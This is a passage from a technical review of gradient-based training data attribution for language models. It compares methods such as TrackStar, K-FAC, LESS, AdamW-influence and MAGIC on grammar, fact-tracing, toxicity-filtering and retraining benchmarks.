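TrackStar placed a passage that states the fact in its top ten for 51.5% of queries. Its mean reciprocal rank over all queries was 0.338. The unsuccessful queries each have a reciprocal rank of at most 1/11, so the successful ones must have a mean reciprocal rank between 0.57 and 0.66. So when a passage that states the fact is in the top ten, it is usually ranked first or second.

Many of its other selections are somewhat related to the query. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages state the fact, and about 40% more share at least part of a name with it. Across all queries, 62% of the selections contain at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that these passages raise the model's general tendency to give that answer. But a passage can also rank highly just because it repeats a word. When the model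 wrongly said that the text "Présent" is in English, one of the top passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was only available in English.

The answer key for the full corpus contains errors because another language model decided whether each passage states the fact. A manual check of 200 of its decisions found that it was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. The list of correct answers is also incomplete. It gives Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian, so the studied model's answer, "actor", counted as a mistake, even though TrackStar found a passage that supports it.

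### Removing a property and training again

A training sentence that states a fact may not be what taught the model that fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried to build an answer key that accounts for this. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus with every sentence that had the property removed. They kept a query only if the first model got it right and the second got it wrong, which is evidence that the removed sentences had taught the property. An attribution method then had to find those sentences, given the first model and the query.

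The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The largest had 356 million parameters. For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences, and the model was right if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The four patterns were:

- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself"
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar, as in "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore"
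- wh-islands, as in "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?"
- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" against "There are all cars"

For each pattern, they drew a pool of 5 million sentences with the same share of relevant sentences as the full corpus. They compared GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC, which all use the cosine similarity between compressed gradients. The methods differ only in how they handle curvature, which GradSim doesn't correct for. The table shows results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

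| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Queries kept | GradSim precision at 10 | TrackStar precision at 10 | K-FAC precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

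K-FAC did best on all four patterns. GradSim came last on three but beat TrackStar by 22 points on wh-islands, although Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest method. The curvature correction mattered most for reflexives, where K-FAC's precision was two and a half times GradSim's. For quantifiers after "there", GradSim was only 9 points behind K-FAC.

BM25 found relevant sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. The researchers identified reflexive sentences by looking for words such as "himself", and the two sentences in each query differ only in such a word, so matching words was enough for a perfect score. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best gradient method on the other two patterns.

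These precision figures depend on which queries are kept. When Sindlinger and colleagues divided each sentence's log-probability by its length before selecting queries, K-FAC's precision rose from 30.3% to 46.2% on reflexives but fell from 50.9% to 27.5% on negative polarity items, where only eight queries were left. The order of the three methods stayed the same.

The filters that define the key also make mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, the wh-island filter caught only 62% of the real cases. If it missed cases at the same rate among a method's selections, a method that returned only real wh-islands would score about 62%, and K-FAC's 50.4% would be close to the practical limit. That assumption may be too pessimistic, because K-FAC scored 85.5% on the "there" pattern even though that pattern's filter caught only 78% of the real cases in the sample.

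### Ranking by a contrast

These precision scores come from an easier problem than an investigator usually faces. A sentence about a boy getting hurt may resemble "The boy hurt himself" because of its subject, whatever its grammar. To remove such matches, Sindlinger and colleagues scored every training example $z$ against both the correct sentence $s^+$ and the incorrect one $s^-$, and ranked by the difference:

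$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-).$$

The scores in this table are invented.

| Training sentence | Score for "The boy hurt himself" | Score for "The boy hurt herself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee. | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| The king crowned himself. | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Ranking by the correct sentence alone would put the knee example first. Ranking by the difference between the two queries cancels most of what they share and puts the reflexive example first.

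Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers after "there", wh-islands and facts, but much lower precision for reflexives and negative polarity items. Someone tracing an ordinary output has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract, so the table's figures for the last two patterns overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

The contrast can also hurt a method. If a query is about which country Paris is in, with France as the correct answer and Germany as the wrong one, BM25's two scores differ only in the country. Subtracting them therefore favors any sentence that mentions France, whether or not it mentions Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when it used only the correct sentence, so its poor result with the contrast is weak evidence that gradient methods trace facts better than a word search.

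### Precision on facts

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They tested one model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They considered only facts whose two names appear together in at least ten training sentences, so each fact has at least ten relevant sentences and precision at 10 can reach 100%.

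TrackStar had the best precision, 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with K-FAC close behind. Picking at random from more than 5 million sentences would give a precision near zero, so the methods find some of the right text, but most of the top ten examples are wrong according to the answer key.

Part of the difficulty is building the answer key. The Wikipedia model got 659 of the eligible facts right. A new model, trained without any sentence that contained both names in a fact, or just one of them if that name was uncommon, still got 398 of these right. The other 261 became the queries. But the filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain these reversals by interference between answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" may make "Prague" the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also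 trained on their data in different orders, so some facts may have changed in either direction by chance. If so, some of the 261 queries don't depend on the removed sentences.

The experimenters deleted many sentences that contained only one of the two names, but counted a retrieved sentence as correct only if it contained both. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be sentences that helped teach the model the fact.

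### What the wrong answers contain

Most of the wrong examples K-FAC returned for grammar were partly relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", it might return "The boy hurt his knee", which also links a male subject to a matching pronoun. For negative polarity items, it returned sentences with a negation but no polarity item, or the reverse. Sindlinger and colleagues regard such sentences as plausible indirect evidence for the pattern. They didn't retrain the model without these sentences, so their experiment can't distinguish sentences that taught the model something from sentences that only look similar.

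The correct results were often close matches too. Among K-FAC's correct results for reflexives, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query, such as "himself" rather than "themselves". The figure was 99% for wh-islands, 89% for quantifiers after "there" and 79% for negative polarity items.

If the rankings reflect learning, a method should find relevant sentences more often for queries that the model learned from those sentences than for queries it did not. K-FAC's precision was higher on the learned queries under nearly every definition of learning that Sindlinger and colleagues tried. For reflexives and wh-islands, however, the difference was small, which suggests that much of the precision on these patterns comes from resemblance between the query and the training sentences.

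For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Another 4% to 9% of results stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country.

About 22% of the top-ten examples were also fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to the scaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

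As a simplified example, suppose each word adds a gradient of length 1 at right angles to those of all other words, and the query's gradient is the sum of the gradients for two names, which has length 1.41. A sentence of 25 words that contains both names has a dot product of 2 with the query and a gradient of length 5. Dividing by both lengths gives a cosine of 2/(5 × 1.41) = 0.28. A fragment of four words with only one of the names has a dot product of 1 and a gradient of length 2, so its cosine is 1/(2 × 1.41) = 0.35. The fragment therefore ranks above the sentence, although it contains half as much of the fact.

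Scaling gradients to unit length therefore replaces one kind of error with another. Chang and colleagues got long, irrelevant passages without it, and Sindlinger and colleagues got fragments when they used it. The cosine is still better for tracing facts, because the dot product did so badly in the full corpus. A developer could get fewer fragments by removing very short texts from the pool before searching.

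### DATE-LM: the same methods on three tasks

The DATE-LM benchmark from Jiao and colleagues applies the same methods to data selection, toxic example filtering and fact tracing. In its results, the methods rank differently depending on the task and on which wrong answers are in the pool.

Studies of data selection measure the score of a model trained on the selected examples rather than precision. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000. The model's average score on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH was 61.2 with LESS and 60.6 with GradSim, both below the 61.8 with random selection. With RDS+, the hidden-state method described earlier, it was 63.0. In selecting pretraining text for a 1-billion-parameter model, GradSim and BM25 both scored 50.3, against 49.8 for random selection, but GradSim took about eleven times as much computation.

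For toxic example filtering, Jiao and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of k. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01, because fewer than 1% of the conversations are unsafe. They then made the task harder by adding conversations in which the assistant refuses a user's harmful request.

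| Method (on Llama-3.1-8B) | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| GradSim | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The refusals lowered the precision of every method that compares training examples with queries, because refusals share the subject and style of the unsafe conversations. They hardly affected WildGuard, a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. A classifier like this is the safer choice for cleaning a dataset.

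The choice of query had an even larger effect. The results above use unsafe answers from the dataset as queries. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers written by the model itself, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one of the three sets of unsafe examples and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another. Both of the lower scores are at or below chance. The researchers attribute this to noisy gradients. The drop is a serious problem for explaining a model's behaviour, because an investigation usually begins with something the model wrote.

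In the fact-tracing task, Jiao and colleagues tried to remove BM25's advantage by planting false facts. They replaced the answers in half of the training examples about a given entity, for instance changing "Italy" to "Canada", so the model learned that caciocavallo cheese comes from Canada. The queries were new prompts on which the model made the same substitution, such as saying that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The relevant training examples were those with the same replacement. The table compares the methods on this test and on the 2022 Wikipedia data, again with Llama-3.1-8B.

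| Method | Recall at 50, planted facts | Mean reciprocal rank, planted facts | Mean reciprocal rank, 2022 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| Hidden states | 0.625 | 0.965 | 0.500 |
| Dot product | 0.226 | 0.303 | 0.010 |
| GradSim | 0.626 | 0.970 | 0.465 |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 0.010 |

BM25 leads by a wide margin on the 2022 data but falls behind hidden states, GradSim and LESS on the planted facts. Much of its earlier lead therefore comes from shared wording. The planted-fact test is also biased, because a relevant example has the same false answer as the query but usually a different subject, so a method can score well by matching the answer alone.

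The best method also differs between the two measures. LESS has the highest mean reciprocal rank on the planted facts, at 0.991, because it nearly always ranks a relevant example first, but GradSim places more of the relevant examples in the top 50. On this evidence, a developer would prefer LESS for finding one convincing source and GradSim for removing all the false examples.

Methods with nearly equal recall can have different effects on the model. Recall was 0.625 for hidden states and 0.626 for GradSim. Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the model. It gave the false answer to 20% of the queries after removal by hidden states, 1% after GradSim, 27% after BM25 and 23% after LESS. The experiment has no comparison with removing random examples, so it is better evidence of the differences between methods than of the size of any one method's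 effect.

### One checkpoint instead of a sum

None of the recent results are for TracIn in its original form. GradSim compares gradients at one checkpoint, while TracIn adds up comparisons from throughout training. Jiao and colleagues also used a single checkpoint for LESS, which normally sums over several. The dot products and cosines in the TrackStar experiments also came from one checkpoint.

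The choice of checkpoint may have been especially bad for GradSim in the grammar and fact experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues computed GradSim only at the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen steadily to zero. TracInCP weights each checkpoint by its learning rate, so it would give that checkpoint almost no weight. The experiments also left out the word embeddings, the layer that had worked best for TracIn in 2022. GradSim's 11.9% on reflexives shows that comparing gradients at one late checkpoint, without a curvature correction, finds few of the relevant sentences, but a sum over checkpoints might not do as badly.

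The 2022 fact-tracing study is the only one of the four that summed over checkpoints, and the sum made little difference. With the fine-tuning checkpoints, the sum had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.486, while the three individual checkpoints scored 0.491, 0.473 and 0.487. With the pretraining checkpoints, the sum scored 0.624 and the individual checkpoints 0.548, 0.630 and 0.603. Summing roughly matched the best checkpoint without the need to know in advance which one that was. But Akyürek and colleagues took all three fine-tuning checkpoints from the first half of the run and used cosine similarity without learning-rate weights, so even this study tested a close variant of TracIn rather than TracIn itself.

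## How far the scores agree with retraining

Precision at k depends on labels marking which training examples ought to matter. Retraining checks the scores without such labels. Experimenters leave out some of the data, train again and see whether the scores predicted the change in the model's output. Gradient dot products have done poorly on this check. Methods that follow a removed example's effect through the rest of training do better, but they take more computation, and most of them lose accuracy on long training runs.

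### Two retraining tests

One test removes an example from a single training step. The experimenters go back to a step $s$ that used the example $z$, take the step without it, and then continue with the original batches in the original order. If training now ends at parameters $\theta'_T$ instead of $\theta_T$, the effect on the query is

$$L(q, \theta'_T) - L(q, \theta_T).$$

They measure this effect for a sample of training examples and compute its Spearman correlation with the attribution scores. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Since the two runs differ only in one example at one step, the random differences between training runs don't hide the effect.

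Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK* to test how well scores predict the effect of training on groups of examples. Experimenters train models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on each query. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over queries.

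Suppose a method estimates that dropping examples A, B, C and D would change the query's loss by 0.05, 0.02, 0 and −0.03.

| Examples dropped | Predicted change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| B and D | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| C and D | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The method gets the order right except for the last two rows, so its LDS on this query is 0.8.

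A method can have a low LDS even if the top of its ranking is right. If it ranked the ten most influential examples correctly but gave thousands of others random scores, most of its predictions would depend mainly on the random scores, because a small random subset rarely contains any of the ten. The LDS is therefore more useful to someone who wants to predict the effect of deleting data than to someone who reads only the top ten results.

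Park and colleagues included TracIn as a baseline when they introduced the score. They tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a BERT model fine-tuned on a language task. They concluded that the accurate existing methods needed far too much computation, because they required training thousands of models, and that the faster ones, including TracIn, were ineffective. Later methods have far outperformed both TracIn and TRAK on the same kind of test, so this comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

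### Following a removed example to the end of training

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived a formula for the effect of a removed example a year before TracIn appeared. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on minibatches.) Leaving $z$ out of a batch of $b$ examples at step $s$ removes its push on the parameters, so the two runs differ after that step by

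$$\theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b} \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

Both runs then train on the same batches, but from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too, by approximately the batch's Hessian, $H_t$, times the difference in parameters. Each later step therefore multiplies the difference by $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying the final difference by the query's gradient gives the estimated change in loss, which Hara and colleagues call a linear influence:

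$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^{\top} (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

If training used the example several times, the formula adds up one such term for each use. TracIn's term for the same step is

$$\frac{\eta_s}{b}\, \nabla L(q, \theta_s)^{\top} \nabla L(z, \theta_s).$$

The formula of Hara and colleagues estimates how much of the help from training step $s$ is left in the finished model. The product in the middle of the formula describes what later training does to the change made at that step. TracIn leaves out this product and uses the query's gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end of training, so it estimates how much the step helped at the time.

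The scores and retraining can rank examples in opposite orders. Suppose a model has two parameters, one with curvature 5 and the other with curvature 0.1. The learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 1 and ten steps remain. The query's gradient is (1, 1) both now and at the end of training.

| Training example | Gradient | TracIn's credit | Share left after ten steps | Estimated effect at the end |
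|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.0003 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 90% | 0.09 |

Each later step halves the difference that A made, because the rest of the data pulls that parameter strongly toward a particular value. Each step removes only 1% of the difference that B made.

This is also where the inverse Hessian in influence functions comes from. If training used an example at every step, and its gradient and the curvature $h$ never changed, the remaining shares would add up to

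$$\eta \big[ 1 + (1 - \eta h) + (1 - \eta h)^2 + \cdots \big] = \frac{1}{h}.$$

The query's gradient can change just as much. In the earlier example with fifty identical copies, it shrinks from −1 at the start of training to about −0.02 at the end. This is one reason TracIn's credit for a copy is so much larger than the effect of removing it.

Hara and colleagues tested the formula on sets of 200 training examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. With logistic regression, the formula scored above 0.9 on all three datasets. With a small neural network, it scored 0.75 on a table of personal data, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on handwritten digits, while influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. The formula needs the parameters from every training step, but when they used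 it to find harmful training images, retracing only the last epoch worked about as well as retracing the whole run.

### Matching the formula to the optimizer

Like TracIn's, this derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so it doesn't match models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They divide the errors of such methods into three kinds:

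- Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the actual training run, for instance because it assumes the wrong optimizer, batches or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm errors come from approximations in the formula, above all the assumption that small changes have proportional effects.
- System errors come from rounding and from hardware that doesn't give exactly the same result twice. They affect retraining as well, and Deng and colleagues found them relatively small.

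A record of the training run is enough to match the batches and the schedule, so the optimizer is the main remaining source of configuration error. Removing an example from an Adam step changes the parameters and both of Adam's running averages, which then affect later steps. With the usual momentum decay rate of 0.9, about 35% of a gradient's contribution to the momentum remains after ten steps. The change in the average of squared gradients also alters the size of later steps. LESS's correction for Adam covers only the step that uses the example.

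Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, follows the change in all three quantities to the end of training. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as their baseline, SGD-influence, which is an efficient version of Hara and colleagues' formula. For large models, AdamW-influence tracks random samples of the parameters and averages the results instead of using random projection.

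For the language models, they removed each of 50 training examples from one step, as in the single-step test above, and averaged the correlations over 256 queries.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.321 | 0.672 |
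| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.393 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for AdamW roughly doubled most of the correlations. Deng and colleagues did not run TracIn in this test. The baseline column doesn't show how well TracIn would do, because SGD-influence includes the later steps that TracIn leaves out.

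A reverse check supports their explanation. When they trained a small image classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence scored 0.047. Each formula works when it matches the optimizer used to train the model.

Even the corrected scores can agree poorly with retraining. At the highest learning rate for Llama, the correlation of 0.276 means the scores account for only about 8% of the variation in the true ranks. These runs were also very short. Training on 512 examples in batches of 8 took 64 steps, so it ended before the learning rate had finished its 100-step warm-up. Some of the remaining error may come from tracking only a sample of the parameters.

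### Why long runs and high learning rates add error

The remaining error comes mostly from treating the effect of a small change as proportional to its size. Consider one parameter, and let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the run with the example and the run without it. If $h$ is the curvature and $c$ is the rate at which the curvature changes, a step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1 - \eta h)\, \delta_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta\, c\, \delta_t^2.$$

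The formula of Hara and colleagues keeps only the first term, so each step adds an error of about $\tfrac{1}{2} \eta c \delta_t^2$. The difference $\delta_t$ starts out proportional to the learning rate at the step where the example is removed, so the error added per step, as a fraction of $\delta_t$, is proportional to $\eta^2$. As long as later steps leave $\delta_t$ about the same size, halving the learning rate cuts the total relative error to a quarter, and doubling the number of remaining steps doubles it.

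Where the curvature is negative, $1 - \eta h$ is greater than 1, so the difference and its accumulated error both grow at every step. Hara and colleagues could prove only a weak guarantee for neural networks, in which the upper bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

For AdamW, Deng and colleagues derive a similar estimate of the error that a step adds to parameter $i$:

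$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t \left( \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{(H_t \delta_t)_i^2}{v_{t,i}} \right),$$

where $\delta_t$ is now the estimated difference in all the parameters and $v_{t,i}$ is Adam's average squared gradient for parameter $i$. The second part arises only because Adam divides by the square root of that average. On small image classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error, so a developer can identify the least reliable scores without retraining.

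The GPT-2 results fit this account. Training on 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens instead of 512 doubles the run from 48 steps to 96. With the longer run, AdamW-influence's correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the higher learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lower one. On the image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates tested. Scores are therefore more trustworthy for examples used near the end of a run than for those used near the start.

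### Selecting data with a short look-ahead

Predictions over fewer training steps are more reliable, so a developer can select data during training instead of scoring a finished run. At each step, Deng and colleagues draw a batch of candidates, estimate how much training on each one now would reduce the loss on some target examples $K$ steps later, and train on the candidates with the largest estimated reductions. A larger $K$ captures more of a candidate's lasting effect but adds more error. With $K = 0$, the score covers only the immediate step, much as TracIn does.

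The best look-ahead depended on the learning rate. On handwritten digits, it was 5 steps at a rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Since 25 steps was the longest look-ahead tested, the best one at 10⁻⁴ may be longer.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instruction data, looking two steps ahead, with questions from TydiQA as the target. They used TracIn to score a finished run, then trained again on the selected data. The table gives perplexity on the test questions (lower is better) when each method kept half of the candidates.

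| Method | When it selects | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | After a complete run | 2.152 | 1.955 |
| AdamW-influence | After a complete run | 1.957 | 1.868 |
| SGD-influence | During training | 2.029 | 1.810 |
| AdamW-influence | During training | 1.886 | 1.764 |

AdamW-influence did better when it selected examples during training than when it scored a complete run, although the gap was well within the variation between runs when the methods kept 80% of the candidates under LoRA. It also did better than SGD-influence when both selected during training. TracIn is most fairly compared with the second row, where AdamW-influence also scored a complete run, and TracIn did worse there too. The experiment has no random baseline, so it doesn't show that any of these methods is worth its computation. LESS has sometimes failed to beat random selection.

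The full fine-tuning runs used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost seven times the highest rate in Llama's retraining test. If the scores keep getting less accurate as the rate rises, scores that cover the whole run would have been very unreliable in this experiment. That would help explain why scores that look only two steps ahead worked better.

### More exact methods and what they cost

Following an example's effect through thousands of training steps requires multiplying thousands of enormous matrices. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates this product. It divides the run into a few segments and, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, treats the curvature and gradients as stable within each one. If the curvature is constant over $K$ steps, the $K$ factors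 reduce to a single power, $(I - \eta H)^K$. SOURCE therefore needs only a few checkpoints, like TracInCP, but still accounts for the learning-rate schedule and for when training used each example.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backward through every step, using the exact derivative of each optimizer update. One backward pass gives every training example a score, which is the exact rate at which the query's loss would change if that example's weight in training changed slightly. The score is only an estimate of the effect of removing the example altogether.

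Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on three instruction collections and tested how well MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC predicted its loss on MMLU questions after random 1% subsets of the data were dropped. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing method about 0.25. MAGIC's scores declined as the share of dropped data rose to 20%, because the straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes. These tests kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so they show how well MAGIC predicts changes to one run.

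Quirke and colleagues repeated the comparison with their Bergson library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and checked the scores for 50 queries against 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

These figures measure predictions for random subsets, so they aren't comparable with the single-example correlations from Deng and colleagues. TrackStar compressed its gradients and EK-FAC did not, which may explain part of the gap between them. Quirke and colleagues did not include TracIn or LESS.

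They also tested whether MAGIC could help choose which data to remove. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on biosecurity-related text, they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC scored as most helpful on a biosecurity exam and retrained. The loss on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%.

MAGIC's main disadvantage is that every query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Tracing the 5,415 factual queries from the C4 search would take at least as much computation as 16,000 training runs. TrackStar and EK-FAC can reuse stored gradients for new queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs by starting each backward pass from a weighted mixture of many queries' gradients, then estimating each query's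 scores from a limited number of well-chosen mixtures.

MAGIC also needs a record of the training run, so it can't trace the pretraining of a model whose developer released only the final parameters. And training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the result erratically. Standard training often isn't smooth, so developers may have to adjust it first.

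### Where exact scores fail

An exact derivative can still be useless over a long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a whole run of 30,518 steps, the gradient it carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, more than standard 32-bit numbers can hold, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained subsets per run, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

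MAGIC worked well when applied only to the hundred or fewer steps after a saved checkpoint. On a model with 152 million parameters, its median LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps. On a smaller model with 256 text blocks per step, the median was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Larger batches also helped, though the experiments didn't fully separate the effects of batch size and number of steps. MAGIC's near-perfect results on fine-tuning therefore don't carry over to pretraining, where a run has far more steps. Scores from a short window can be accurate, but they cover only the data used in that window.

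Lee and colleagues also tested GradSim, with plain dot products, at the start of six of these windows. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, while MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. Using several checkpoints, as TracInCP does, might have helped, but they did not test this. Someone reading GradSim's rankings would still have had no reason to doubt them. The query was an arithmetic problem, and GradSim placed arithmetic among the most helpful examples and web text among the most harmful.

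## Whether gradient similarity follows answer format or task content

LESS may select a training example because it requires the same kind of reasoning as the target task, or just because its answer looks similar. Xia and colleagues favour the first explanation, writing that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues" to find data that exercises the skills a task needs. Kim and colleagues argue that gradients mostly reflect the form of the answer.

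It is hard to tell whether gradient similarity follows answer format or task content because tasks of the same kind usually share a format. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, are often multiple-choice, so a method that matched knowledge would select many of the same examples as one that matched lettered answers.

### A Bengali question and its English match

Xia and colleagues' main example is a TydiQA question in Bengali. It comes with a passage on the history of Bengal and asks when Bengal was divided; the answer is 1905. BM25 and a hidden-state method selected Bengali texts with unrelated tasks: filling in a missing word and classifying hate speech. LESS selected an English example about quantum computing, which asks in what year researchers showed that a quantum computer was possible. The answer, 1998, is in the accompanying passage.

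Xia and colleagues conclude that LESS matches the type of reasoning without relying heavily on surface cues. LESS certainly wasn't matching language or topic here. But both examples ask for a date from a passage and have answers that are little more than a year, so they share a format as well as a task.

The sources LESS selects from leave the same ambiguity, because they resemble the target tasks in format at least as much as in skill. For MMLU, LESS drew mostly on FLAN V2, which Xia and colleagues find intuitive because MMLU is multiple-choice. For TydiQA it favoured Dolly, which has many questions about a passage, and for BBH it favoured the CoT collection, whose answers include written-out reasoning.

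Kim and colleagues cite one earlier experiment on this question, in which Yihan Wang and others shuffled a dataset's labels. Shuffling breaks the link between questions and answers but keeps the format, and early in fine-tuning the gradients followed the format. The experiment used a single dataset, whereas LESS compares examples from different datasets.

### Separating the task from the format

Kim and colleagues separated answer format from task content by putting the same questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, which fall into three classes. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (questions about passages), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code).

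| Class | Formats | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgment | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice among four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d | B |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for data | {"answer": "Paris"} |

This produced 35 datasets. For example, mathematics problems answered True or False have the same task as mathematics problems answered in JSON, and the same format as trivia questions answered True or False.

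For each dataset, they computed the gradients of 64 examples, using only the loss on the answer. They left out the word-embedding and output tables so that shared words in the answers could not produce the similarity. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all 4,096 pairs made up of one example from each.

This average understates how well two datasets align if the individual gradients are noisy. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each gradient in dataset $A$ as a mixture of a direction $\mu_A$, which the whole dataset shares, and independent noise. The average cosine between different examples within $A$, written $c_A$, measures how strong the shared part is. Under this model, noise shrinks the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by a known factor, the square root of $c_A$ times $c_B$. Dividing by that factor gives an estimate of how well the two shared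 directions line up:

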